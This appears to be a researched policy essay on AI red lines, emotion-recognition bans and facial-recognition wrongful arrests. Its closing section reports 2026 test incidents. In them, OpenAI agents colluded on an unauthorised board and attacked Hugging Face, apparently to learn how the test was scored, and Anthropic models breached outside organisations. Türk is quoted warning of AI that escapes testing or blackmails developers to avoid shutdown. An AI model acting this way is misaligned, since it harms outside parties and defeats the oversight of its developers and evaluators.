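A ban on superintelligence limits a system's overall ability, while a capability red line prohibits a particular ability. A system that is worse than people at most things could still breach the Beijing limits by copying itself. A laboratory might also build a superintelligent system without breaching the Beijing limit on self-improvement, if its staff approved and assisted with every step. But that system would breach other limits, since it could almost certainly help to design weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Strictly enforcing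 the whole Beijing list would therefore probably prevent superintelligence.

For a regulator, the difference is mostly practical, because an inspector can at least try to test whether a model can copy itself, but nobody knows in advance which training run would produce a superintelligence. A halt to recursive self-improvement falls between the two proposals, since it targets one capability but would also close what may be the fastest route to superintelligence. Aguirre said that companies could still build "controllable AI tools" to cure diseases and make scientific discoveries.

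### Do red lines distract from present harms?

Critics object that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people AI already harms, such as those the police wrongly arrest after a false face match. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin rights group AlgorithmWatch, made a related complaint about the September call. As cash.ch reported in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said society was losing control of the companies that make the technology, and that politicians had overlooked this. He added that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wanted governments to enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, with the threat of prison for executives and fines in the billions.

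Many supporters of red lines also work on present harms, which weakens the charge. Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, signed the Global Call, as did the head of Reporters Without Borders. Brakel took his demand for a limit on self-improvement from the current UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. Aguirre and Spielkamp both want executives to face criminal penalties, which a government could introduce while negotiating a treaty. If the fear of irreversible harm is justified, existing law is not enough, because prosecution after a catastrophe would come too late to protect anyone.

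The objection is stronger when it concerns priorities. Human rights was one of the seven domains at the Athens Roundtable but is missing from the six that the Global Call's organisers now present as common ground. Campaigners seeking limits that every government will accept have a reason to leave out surveillance, because many governments want to use it. Spielkamp's warning about delay has also held up so far, since a year of diplomacy produced promises to test and report while companies remained free to build the systems that the Beijing scientists wanted to forbid.

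## The case for having both, and the case against either

Some campaigners want both use bans and capability red lines. They want governments to stop police from scanning crowds and laboratories from building systems that nobody can control. Other people oppose any limits on AI models, either because they think governments should regulate products instead or because they would rather prepare society to cope with accidents. Many AI researchers fear the dangers but doubt that anyone can write a workable red line.

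### Why rights groups and safety groups can sign one list

The combined list is older than the Beijing statement. The 2018 Universal Guidelines for AI prohibited secret profiling and social scoring, and Randolph and Rotenberg recall that the guidelines also urged a duty to terminate any system no longer under human control. *Governing AI Together*, by the Global Network Initiative, describes a meeting in Geneva where participants asked for agreed red lines, duties on developers to keep systems controllable, and recognition that human rights law applies throughout an AI system's life.

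Human rights law makes this alliance possible because it protects life and health as well as privacy, so an engineered pandemic and a surveillance network can both threaten rights. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, wrote in an open letter on 14 September 2026 that "all human rights are at risk", including the rights to life, food and privacy, according to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*. In June, his office had published a report on states' duties to people throughout the lifecycle of AI systems (University of Padua Human Rights Centre, 2026). If those duties apply during development, human rights bodies have a reason to examine a laboratory's work before anyone has used its model.

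Global Partners Digital supports red lines to protect human agency. It argues that the practices it wants banned all reduce people to "objects of control". A system that nobody could switch off might do the same, but Global Partners Digital doesn't make that argument. All its examples are uses or purposes, and it proposes no red lines on capabilities, though its position leaves room for them. It mentions dangerous capabilities only when it asks the UN's scientific panel for evidence on "high-risk AI capabilities and uses".

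Türk has gone further, and his emphasis has changed. At a summit in India in February 2026, he warned about inequality, bias and real-world harm (Sharma, 2026, *UN rights chief*). On 7 September, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, he told the UN Human Rights Council that AI could pose an existential risk (Türk, 2026, *HRC63*). He said AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. He asked the countries that host AI companies, and those in the companies' supply chains, to agree on red lines, but did not say what the red lines should be. He also wanted independent verification.

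Safety groups gain a body of law that governments already accept, and allies who work with people AI has already harmed. Those allies help them answer the charge that they care only about the future. Rights groups gain influence over developers, and probably more attention from politicians who fear catastrophe more than face recognition. Both groups also object to how few people hold power over AI. Türk said in the same speech that "a handful of men" have almost unlimited power over it.

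### What is lost when surveillance and self-replication share a heading

Global Partners Digital's appeal to existing human rights law works for mass surveillance, because a government that scans every face in a square restricts people's privacy, and a court can judge whether the restriction was justified. But a model that copies itself during a test has not restricted anyone's rights. A court could rely on the state's duty to protect life, but it would then have to decide how likely a disaster was.

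Global Partners Digital's test of inherent harm fits capability red lines badly, because a general-purpose model has no single purpose. These red lines therefore need a separate argument, based on irreversible harm and the difficulty of control. Campaigners who use the human rights argument for the whole list of bans and red lines leave the entries on self-replication and weapons poorly defended.

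Using "red lines" for both kinds of rule also creates a political problem. Hardly any government wants software that spreads beyond its control, so a government could praise red lines with that danger in mind and go on buying surveillance cameras. UN experts already use the phrase for systems such as real-time facial recognition, which one of them called "fundamentally incompatible with human rights" in a statement on ReliefWeb. Two governments could therefore both endorse red lines without agreeing to prohibit any of the same things.

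Türk's texts show how easily a focus on one kind of limit can leave the other neglected. In his September speech, he condemned digital surveillance as a tool of repression in Angola, Myanmar and Serbia, and supported a prohibition on weapons that kill without human involvement. He made both remarks separately from his call for red lines. In the open letter a week later, he cited discrimination and surveillance as proof that AI's harms "are not hypothetical". Yet the activity he asked companies to limit immediately, according to The Tribune, was recursive self-improvement. For present harms, he relied mainly on ongoing checks of how companies affect human rights.

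The EU has the opposite gap, because its bans mainly concern uses. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) contrasts those bans with Türk's remark about AI that is too powerful, which it treats as a capability threshold. The remark is closer to a behaviour red line, because it concerns escape and blackmail, which are things a system does. A weaker model might do them even if a stronger one does not.

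All of this is a reason to write the two kinds of rule separately, with different grounds and different people bound by each, not to give up either. The same coalition could still campaign for both, and could ask for some measures that would help with breaches of either kind. Türk, for example, wants companies to report serious incidents, an independent body to investigate them at once with full access, and identifiable people to remain responsible for whatever an AI agent does.

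### Regulating applications but leaving models free

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, compares an AI model to an electric motor. The same motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, so he thinks regulators should judge the finished product. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research and teaching group fast.ai, distinguishes releasing a model from deploying it in a product. In 2024, when California was considering a safety bill for large models, he argued that developers cannot guarantee what other people will do with a raw model, so a law requiring such a guarantee would stop them from releasing models openly. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has urged American lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development.

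All three have money at stake. Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies, Howard's company Answer.AI builds on openly released models, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI developers. The rules Ng prefers could also burden companies he funds, because many start-ups build applications and would have to obey them. The argument still deserves an answer, because a model does have many uses and strict duties on developers would be easiest for the richest companies to meet.

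The motor comparison is compatible with use bans but not with capability red lines. A lawmaker who accepted it could still forbid schools to use AI to read pupils' emotions, because that rule applies to the machine rather than the motor.

The hack of Hugging Face counts against this position, because OpenAI's agents attacked the company during a test, before there was any product to regulate. Howard's distinction might still cover the attack, since a laboratory that gives a model tools and a network connection has arguably deployed it. But a regulator with that view would have to supervise testing inside laboratories, and testing is part of the development that Andreessen Horowitz wants governments not to regulate.

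Supporters of open models drew a different lesson from the attack. Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and had turned to Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The Trump administration had required American companies to limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before release. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, responded by launching the Open Secure AI Alliance. More than 40 organisations joined and promised to develop and share open tools for protecting software and AI agents. Platformer described the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort to present open models as safety tools while regulators consider limiting them.

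Nvidia has an obvious commercial motive, but its complaint is fair because the restriction kept a dangerous ability from the victim while the developer's own agents still had it. This is a strong argument against limits that apply only at release, but a weaker one against a red line on the ability itself, which would have covered OpenAI's agents too. An American red line would not, however, have bound the Chinese developers whose models Hugging Face used.

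### "AI as Normal Technology"

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a fuller argument against limits on models. They accept that AI may transform society, like electricity, the car and the internet before it (Thompson, 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). But they reject the expectation that a sudden jump in ability will produce a sudden jump in consequences.

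They expect AI to affect the world in stages. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each. New methods, such as language models, come first, followed by products, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters then use the editor to make simple apps. People adapt more widely only later, perhaps to software personalised for each user. Narayanan stresses the "big gap between models and products", and notes that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

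Each stage of developing and deploying AI takes time. A self-driving car, for example, has to meet failures on real roads to learn from them, and the public may not want to be test subjects. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra summarises the idea this way in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), before questioning Narayanan about it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, according to a summary of their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. That would give governments, companies and individuals many chances to intervene.

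They conclude that governments should aim for resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and they distrust attempts to keep powerful models in few hands. They argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud. They also argue that if only a few companies hold the best models, a failure at one of them does more damage.

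Critics doubt that AI will leave society enough time to adapt. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that superintelligent AI could bring changes unlike those of earlier technologies. It also suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, though that wouldn't show that the essay is wrong. The important question is whether people would survive the first serious failure and have time to learn from it. Better software security helps whoever the attacker is, and faster vaccine production helps wherever a virus came from, but neither offers much protection against a system that can adapt faster than the people defending against it.

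The July attack is a problem for the claim that risks arise at deployment, since OpenAI had not released the agents. It is less of a problem for the case for resilience, since Hugging Face did find tools to defend itself. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for 100 million dollars' worth of computing power to build defences and for details of the hack that others could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, and a supporter of resilience would ask for roughly the same things.

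In June 2026, the month before the attack, the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan) still described AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". When an interviewer for Persuasion (2026) suggested to Narayanan that anything on the scale of electricity seems rather abnormal, he replied that AI is "a technology to be taken seriously".

### What AI researchers told interviewers

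Doubts about red lines also come from people who take the danger very seriously. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that could take over AI research. Twenty of them called this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet they were split on whether red lines were a good idea.

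The sample was small and far from random. The team invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Ten came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. One author developed the categories alone, and the team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort the transcripts by position. The study is therefore more useful for learning what the arguments are than for estimating how many researchers hold each view.

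The interviewers asked about red lines as triggers for a response, not necessarily as bans, though they also had an optional question about a treaty under which AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves autonomously. Even supporters of red lines saw problems:

- Besides the tension between precision and relevance, self-improvement is hard to define at all, since AI already helps to write and optimise the software it runs on.
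- Checking would be "a nightmare", according to a researcher at a leading company. Some thought enforcement would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.
- Timing is hard to get right. A limit set too early blocks useful work, and one set too late does nothing.

Another company researcher expected fixed thresholds to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might pass them without much happening. A former company researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This is partly praise, because a crude rule is visible and harder to argue away than an official's judgement.

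Field and colleagues report that almost all participants favoured transparency measures. The most common proposals were to require companies to report how far they have automated their research, to give outsiders more information about the models companies use internally, and to maintain human oversight. However, only five people clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, so support for reporting does not imply opposition to red lines. Transparency might matter a great deal because half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves.

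The industry has moved towards these proposals since the interviews. More than 1,200 people joined the AI workers' July appeal to Washington (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluation of models and more coordination between companies and between governments. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). Türk welcomed the proposal but said voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient".

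The July attack weakens the case for relying on transparency alone. A duty to report would have informed the public about the attack, but only after the agents had broken in. Both sides of the argument about timing can also cite the attack. By Türk's standard, an AI system that escapes its testing environment is already too powerful, so governments that adopted his red line today would be late. The researcher who expected thresholds to look silly could reply that AI crossed this one without causing a catastrophe.

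## Banning emotion recognition because the science is weak

The EU bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools partly because its lawmakers doubted that the technology works, but they left it legal at borders and in shops. The ban is therefore a good test of whether weak science can justify a prohibition and how far such a prohibition should reach.

### How software gets from a face to a feeling

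An emotion recognition system records a person with a sensor, usually a camera or a microphone. Software reduces the recording to features. For faces, these are often "action units", numbered movements from a catalogue called the Facial Action Coding System. Unit 4 lowers the brow, and unit 12 pulls the corners of the lips. Human raters label a large number of recordings with the emotion they think each one shows, and the model learns which features go with which label. Given a new face, it produces a score for each emotion. Microsoft's version, which the company has withdrawn, gave scores for seven emotions and "neutral".

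Software can measure facial movements fairly well. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) report in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* that it was more than 90 per cent accurate, judged against expert human coders, when the faces were posed, well lit and seen from the front. In a 2017 contest with less controlled pictures, accuracy was below 83 per cent. Detection has probably improved since then.

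The labels are a deeper problem, because a rater who writes "angry" under a photograph doesn't know what the person felt. A model that matches the raters perfectly has only learned how people read faces, including their mistakes. Engineers cannot replace the raters with a direct measurement of emotion, because Barrett and colleagues found no bodily or brain measure that reliably distinguishes one emotion from another. When people are angry, for instance, their skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers usually ask people how they feel instead, but some people are unaware of an emotion or cannot describe it.

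Raters also agree more when they have fewer answers to choose from. When they pick from a short list of emotions, most say a scowl means anger. When researchers told them stories about determination or puzzlement instead, they matched scowling faces to those states.

### What the 2019 review found

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They asked whether people who feel an emotion make the expected face (reliability), whether people who don't feel it rarely make that face (specificity), and whether both patterns hold across situations and cultures (generality).

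The evidence that people reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion was weak. In a statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, they did so in 22 per cent of emotional episodes on average, with a range of 11 to 35 per cent depending on the emotion. By a convention in the field, 20 to 39 per cent counts as weak evidence and 70 per cent or more as strong. Results were similar outside the laboratory. In one study, only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters gave the cheek-raising smile that is supposed to show genuine happiness, and all eight were interacting with other people at the time.

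Specificity is mostly unknown because few studies report how often people make a face without feeling the matching emotion. Yet an employer needs this figure most, because an employer who sees a scowl wants to know the probability that the person is angry. Reliability is the probability that an angry person scowls.

Suppose that employees are angry in 50 of every 1,000 moments and scowl in 22 per cent of those, which makes 11 scowls. Suppose they also scowl in 5 per cent of the other 950 moments because they are concentrating or confused, which adds about 48. Software that detected every scowl and reported it as anger would be wrong about four times in five, because only 11 of the 59 scowls come from anger. It would also miss 39 of the 50 angry moments. A better camera would not help, because the software already detects every scowl. The 22 per cent comes from the review, and the other numbers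 are invented for the example.

On generality, Barrett and colleagues found no studies that measured how people in small, remote societies spontaneously move their faces when they feel an emotion. Some studies have examined how people in these societies read faces. For example, Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see a threat of attack in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western researchers call fear.

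The reviewers conclude that a facial movement's meaning depends heavily on context, and that attempts to read feelings from faces alone are "at best incomplete and at worst entirely lack validity".

### The best defence of the technology

Many psychologists disagree with at least part of this. The basic-emotion approach, which Paul Ekman made influential, holds that each emotion has a typical expression, which people then vary or suppress, as when someone who is angry with a manager smiles. On this view, the link between face and feeling is real, and the low figure for reliability partly reflects people hiding what they feel. Barrett and colleagues reply that expressions vary far too much for concealment to explain the low figure. The dispute matters less for a workplace ban than it seems, because if employees hide their feelings from managers, software that reads their faces will mostly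 detect the expressions they put on.

A more practical defence is that a weak signal can still be useful. In laboratory studies, people made the expected face more often than chance for every emotion except fear. A film studio that averages a thousand viewers' reactions might learn something, because many of the individual errors would cancel out. A manager judging one employee cannot average the errors away. This defence therefore supports some uses of emotion recognition, but not those the EU has banned.

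Later research has not supported the idea that each emotion has a standard facial expression. According to Northeastern Global News' *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI*, researchers used machine learning to analyse how actors portray emotions. The actors posed the same emotion in many different ways, and similar poses did not reliably go with the same emotion. Because the expressions were posed, the study provides little evidence about spontaneous ones. But actors would have good reason to use a standard expression for each emotion if audiences could recognise it.

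### What the EU forbids, and its two reasons

The ban in Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or gestures. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* analyses recital 44, the part of the Act's preamble that gives the reasons for the ban. One reason is scientific, and the recital lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues identified. The other is the imbalance of power at work and in education, where a system's reading of someone's emotions could lead to unfair treatment.

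The Commission's guidelines interpret the banned settings broadly. The workplace includes remote work and job interviews, and education includes admissions. They interpret the exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses are allowed only for certified medical devices, and "safety" means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot rely on the exceptions to justify monitoring staff for burnout or to prevent fraud.

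### Four cases under the guidelines

In its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), the European Commission asks authorities to assess each case individually, but its examples show the limits of the ban.

A call centre may not use voice software to track its employees' emotions. It may use the software on customers, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a law firm's summary. Both voices are on the same call, so the company must make sure it isn't tracking its staff too. It may also use such tools for employees' personal training if it keeps the results from human resources staff, as HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports. This exception makes sense if the concern is employers' power over staff, but not if it is accuracy,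 because software that misreads anger would train people badly.

The scientific case is also less complete here, because the 2019 review covered faces and a ban on voice software needs separate evidence. Other laws may protect the customers. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken EU privacy law by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees, and ordered the bank to stop.

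An employer can use AI to score the mood of employees' emails without breaking the ban, because the guidelines exclude emotions inferred from written text. Neither of the Act's two reasons for the ban explains this exclusion well. The employer has just as much power over the staff, and the Act doesn't require proof that software detects emotions more accurately from words than from faces. Perhaps the best justification is that people choose their words more deliberately than their facial movements, so analyzing their messages reveals less that they meant to keep private.

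A haulage firm may use a camera-based alarm to warn tired drivers without relying on the safety exception, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state and not an emotion. This distinction has a good scientific basis, since engineers can check whether a driver who triggered the alarm then nodded off or drifted out of the lane. If the firm added a feature to detect irritation, it would need the exception. It would have to show an explicit need for the feature, and it could not reuse the data to assess its drivers.

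The ban would not cover a border system that looks for signs of lying in travellers' faces, because the travellers are not at work or in education. Lying may also count as an intention, and the ban mentions only emotions, although the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes intentions. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers both, while the guidelines leave the question open. A border agency would probably break the law if it used software to read nervousness in people applying to be guards, since recruitment counts as the workplace, but it could use the same software on an asylum seeker.

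### Why allow it at a border or in a shop?

If the science is too weak to justify managers using emotion recognition, it is also too weak to justify border guards using it. Defenders of the Act can answer that the ban depends on an imbalance of power as well as weak science. The science is equally weak everywhere, but a wrong reading does the most harm where one side has power over the other.

This is a reasonable answer for most shops. A customer who dislikes the cameras can leave, and an advertisement chosen for the wrong mood does little damage. The answer is less convincing when a shop uses the software to pick out suspicious customers, and it doesn't hold at the border. A traveller can't go elsewhere, and a wrong reading could contribute to a refusal of entry. Travellers also come from many cultures, and researchers have failed to establish that emotion recognition works across them.

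The EU's data protection bodies took a more consistent position while the Act was still a proposal. They called using AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted a general ban, with exceptions for specified purposes such as health and research. Lawmakers instead classified uses outside work and education as high-risk, which allows them if they meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

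Several respondents to a 2025 consultation asked the European Commission to extend the ban to sensitive settings such as migration. The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, published in May 2026, rejected the idea for now. The Commission said it lacked empirical evidence that the high-risk rules did not sufficiently protect fundamental rights, and marked the subject for further consideration.

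This is a poor reason, because the high-risk rules had not yet begun to apply, so nobody could have collected evidence that they had failed. They were due to start in August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus has since postponed them to December 2027. The reason also doesn't address the scientific objection. The high-risk rules are based on the assumption that a developer can make a system good enough through testing and supervision, but neither will help if a face does not reveal whether someone is lying.

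The Commission could have made a better case for waiting by pointing to the accuracy requirement. If regulators enforce it strictly, a border lie detector that doesn't work should never reach the market, and a separate ban would add little. This argument assumes that regulators are willing to reject a product that border agencies want to buy.

### What if the software worked?

An emotion reader would still be illegal at work even if it were accurate, because Article 5(1)(f) makes no exception for accuracy. The European Commission notes that only new legislation can change the article. But lawmakers would lose one of their two reasons for the ban, the weak science, and companies would press them to repeal it.

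The other reason would probably become stronger. Barrett and colleagues think a reliable system would have to combine many signals, such as facial movements, posture, gait, tone of voice, bodily changes and even brain activity. It might also have to study each person across many situations. An employer using such a system would have to monitor its staff far more closely than a webcam does. Employees can now keep some feelings to themselves, and a working system would take that away.

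The power imbalance at work is therefore enough to justify a permanent ban there, even if the science improves. At borders, as with police facial recognition, weak science justifies only a temporary ban, and a permanent one needs an argument about the power of the state.

A test showing that software can read anger would weaken the case for banning it, but under a capability red line, a test showing that a model can help design a biological weapon would be the reason to forbid the model. Companies that sell emotion recognition therefore have a motive to exaggerate what their products can do, while developers close to a red line have a motive to understate what their models can do. Regulators who rely on companies' own tests would need to check for inflated scores in emotion recognition products and hidden abilities in models near a red line.

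## Documented harm and anticipated harm as grounds for a ban

Most people who want a ban say it would prevent harm, but they disagree about whether the harm must already have happened. Critics of capability red lines often argue that governments should act on injuries they can count, because fear of future machines could justify forbidding almost anything. Supporters reply that proof may come too late if the harm is irreversible. Some of the best-documented victims of AI are people American police have arrested after a false face match. The best evidence so far for the dangers that red lines address comes from AI agents that attacked real organisations during tests in 2026.

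### Counting wrongful arrests

American police have wrongly arrested at least 16 people because of a false facial recognition match, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University. Her count was reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* in September 2026. Other counts that year were lower. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gave at least nine as of March, Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* listed 14 in April, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* gave 15 in June.

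Yu and Wessler work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against police use of the technology and represents some of the people arrested. But they name each person and give the place and month of the arrest, so anyone can check the list. They can add a case only once it becomes public, for example through a lawsuit or a news report, which can take years. The fourteenth person, Kimberlee Williams, went to jail in June 2021. Officers can also hide their use of the software. Yu and Wessler say police didn't tell the court about it when they applied for a warrant against Williams.

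The true number is therefore probably higher than 16. The number of searches police run is also unknown, so nobody can say whether 16 wrongful arrests in more than seven years is a high or low rate.

Williams's case began when a bank investigator sent a picture of a fraud suspect to a national mailing list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition and replied with her name. Detectives thought she looked like the suspect. They did not check whether Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, could have been at the Maryland banks. She spent six months in jail and lost her job.

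Police often try to confirm a facial recognition match by showing a witness a line-up of photographs. The software searches for faces that resemble the suspect, so an innocent person it finds will also resemble the suspect. Officers then choose the other photographs for their likeness to that person rather than to the suspect, as the ACLU explained in a lawsuit quoted in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). The witness picks the face closest to the suspect's, which is the one the software found. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the arrests to such line-ups.

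Reason reports that face recognition software flagged Jalil Richardson as an 85 per cent match for a man selling a stolen car in Florida. Richardson spent 86 days in jail, although he lived 400 miles away and time cards showed that he was at work. The 85 per cent is a similarity score, not the chance that he was guilty. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, from NIST, the US standards agency that tests face recognition software, warns against reading such scores as probabilities. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office denies that the match was the deciding factor. The only other investigative step Reason mentions is a photo line-up.

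### Would a narrower rule have prevented the arrests?

These cases are strong evidence that police put too much trust in matches. They justify a ban only if a milder rule would not have worked, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, was in jail from July to December 2025 over bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota, after Fargo police acted on a mistaken facial recognition match. According to her lawsuit, police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match but declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. The two forces' different responses fit the view in Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* that police bias and bad procedure are the root problems.

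American law may already forbid what Fargo's police allegedly did. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a detective over his arrest for cheque fraud. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). But the detective's department already had a policy of treating face recognition matches only as leads. Osorio still spent two weeks in custody, although he had been at work in Nebraska at the time of the crime, according to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*. A right to sue compensates people for a wrongful arrest but does not prevent it.

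Detroit has a stricter rule. After its police wrongly arrested three people, a 2024 settlement barred officers from seeking a warrant based only on a facial recognition match and a photo line-up. Facial recognition searches have fallen by 91 per cent since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), an automated summary of a news report. The latest Detroit arrest on Yu and Wessler's list dates from February 2023. This is encouraging, but more cases could still surface, and the fall in searches might explain the improvement just as well as the rule does.

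More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of facial recognition. A ban on police searches would not necessarily have protected Williams, because someone outside the investigating forces ran the search that named her. Her lawyers want Maryland's police to stop relying on searches by outsiders, according to Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026). The arrests justify forbidding police to arrest anyone without evidence independent of the match. Justifying a total ban also requires the argument about police power.

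### Whose faces the software confuses

Most people known to have suffered these arrests are Black, and US government tests show that the software confuses some groups' faces more often than others'. NIST searched for visa-style photographs in a database of border-crossing pictures of about 350,000 people, using country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. In results that NIST highlighted in December 2025, the false-match rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. Elsewhere in the results, the gap was no more than threefold.

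NIST cautions against applying these ratios to other databases, because a group with more people in the database has more chances to produce a false match. Group size might account for a little of the East Asian figure, since the database held over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women. It can't account for the West African figure, because the database held fewer than half as many West African women as Eastern European women.

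Better software might close the gap in false match rates between demographic groups, but better cameras would not. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that these rates vary even when the pictures are good, possibly because developers trained the software on too few faces from some groups. NIST found in 2019 that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate, and Biometric Update says the top-ranked ones now show very small differences. Unequal error rates are therefore a good reason to keep bad products away from the police, but a weak reason for a permanent ban on all of them.

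### 50,000 faces and ten wanted people

Even accurate software can produce mostly false alerts when police scan a crowd, because so few people in the crowd are wanted. Suppose cameras scan 50,000 faces, ten of which belong to people on a watchlist. If the software detects 90 per cent of those ten and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other faces, it produces nine true alerts and about 50 false ones. An officer who stops everyone it flags will be wrong more than five times in six.

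| False alerts | Wanted people in the crowd | True alerts | False alerts produced | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 faces | 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 1 per 10,000 faces | 10 | 9 | about 5 | 64% |
| 1 per 10,000 faces | 1 | 0.9 on average | about 5 | 15% |

Cutting the software's error rate to a tenth makes most alerts correct, but most are false again if only one wanted person is in the crowd. A legal accuracy standard can't guarantee that most stops will be justified, because that also depends on where police put the cameras and how many people they are looking for.

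Police can reduce false alerts by requiring a higher similarity score, but the software will miss more of the people they are looking for. The same cut-off also produces different false-alert rates for different groups. If the rate is one in 10,000 for one group and 19 times higher for another, a person in the second group has about a one in 530 chance of triggering a false alert each time they pass a camera.

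This arithmetic applies to live scanning. Williams, Richardson, Lipps and Osorio were harmed by a different practice, in which someone uses a picture from a past crime to search for a name. The EU's ban covers only live identification, so Article 5 permits a practice that has caused some of the best-documented harm.

Live facial recognition has also caused documented harm. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used it to look for shoplifters, and the Federal Trade Commission reported thousands of false matches. Staff confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In 2023 the commission banned Rite Aid from using the technology in its stores for five years. The ban followed the evidence closely, since it was temporary and applied to the company that had done the harm.

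### What AI agents did in the summer of 2026

Until 2026, much of the evidence that AI agents might escape control came from staged experiments. Schwab and colleagues recount that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of agents that, during tests, acted without permission against real systems and people.

The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July.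 OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The UK institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs.

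These incidents show that agents from more than one developer can attack outsiders without being told to, and that a leading company can take a week to find out. They do not show that agents would cause mass deaths, spread beyond recovery or resist a determined attempt to shut them down, so those dangers are still forecasts.

The UK figure is a rate, unlike the count of wrongful arrests. Something went wrong in about one run in twelve. But the runs were tests designed to find out what agents can do, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI's agents were also being tested, in their case on hacking, which makes their behaviour less surprising and is a fair reason to doubt that they would do the same during ordinary tasks such as booking flights. It is less reassuring about the tests themselves, because developers have to run them to discover whether a model is dangerous.

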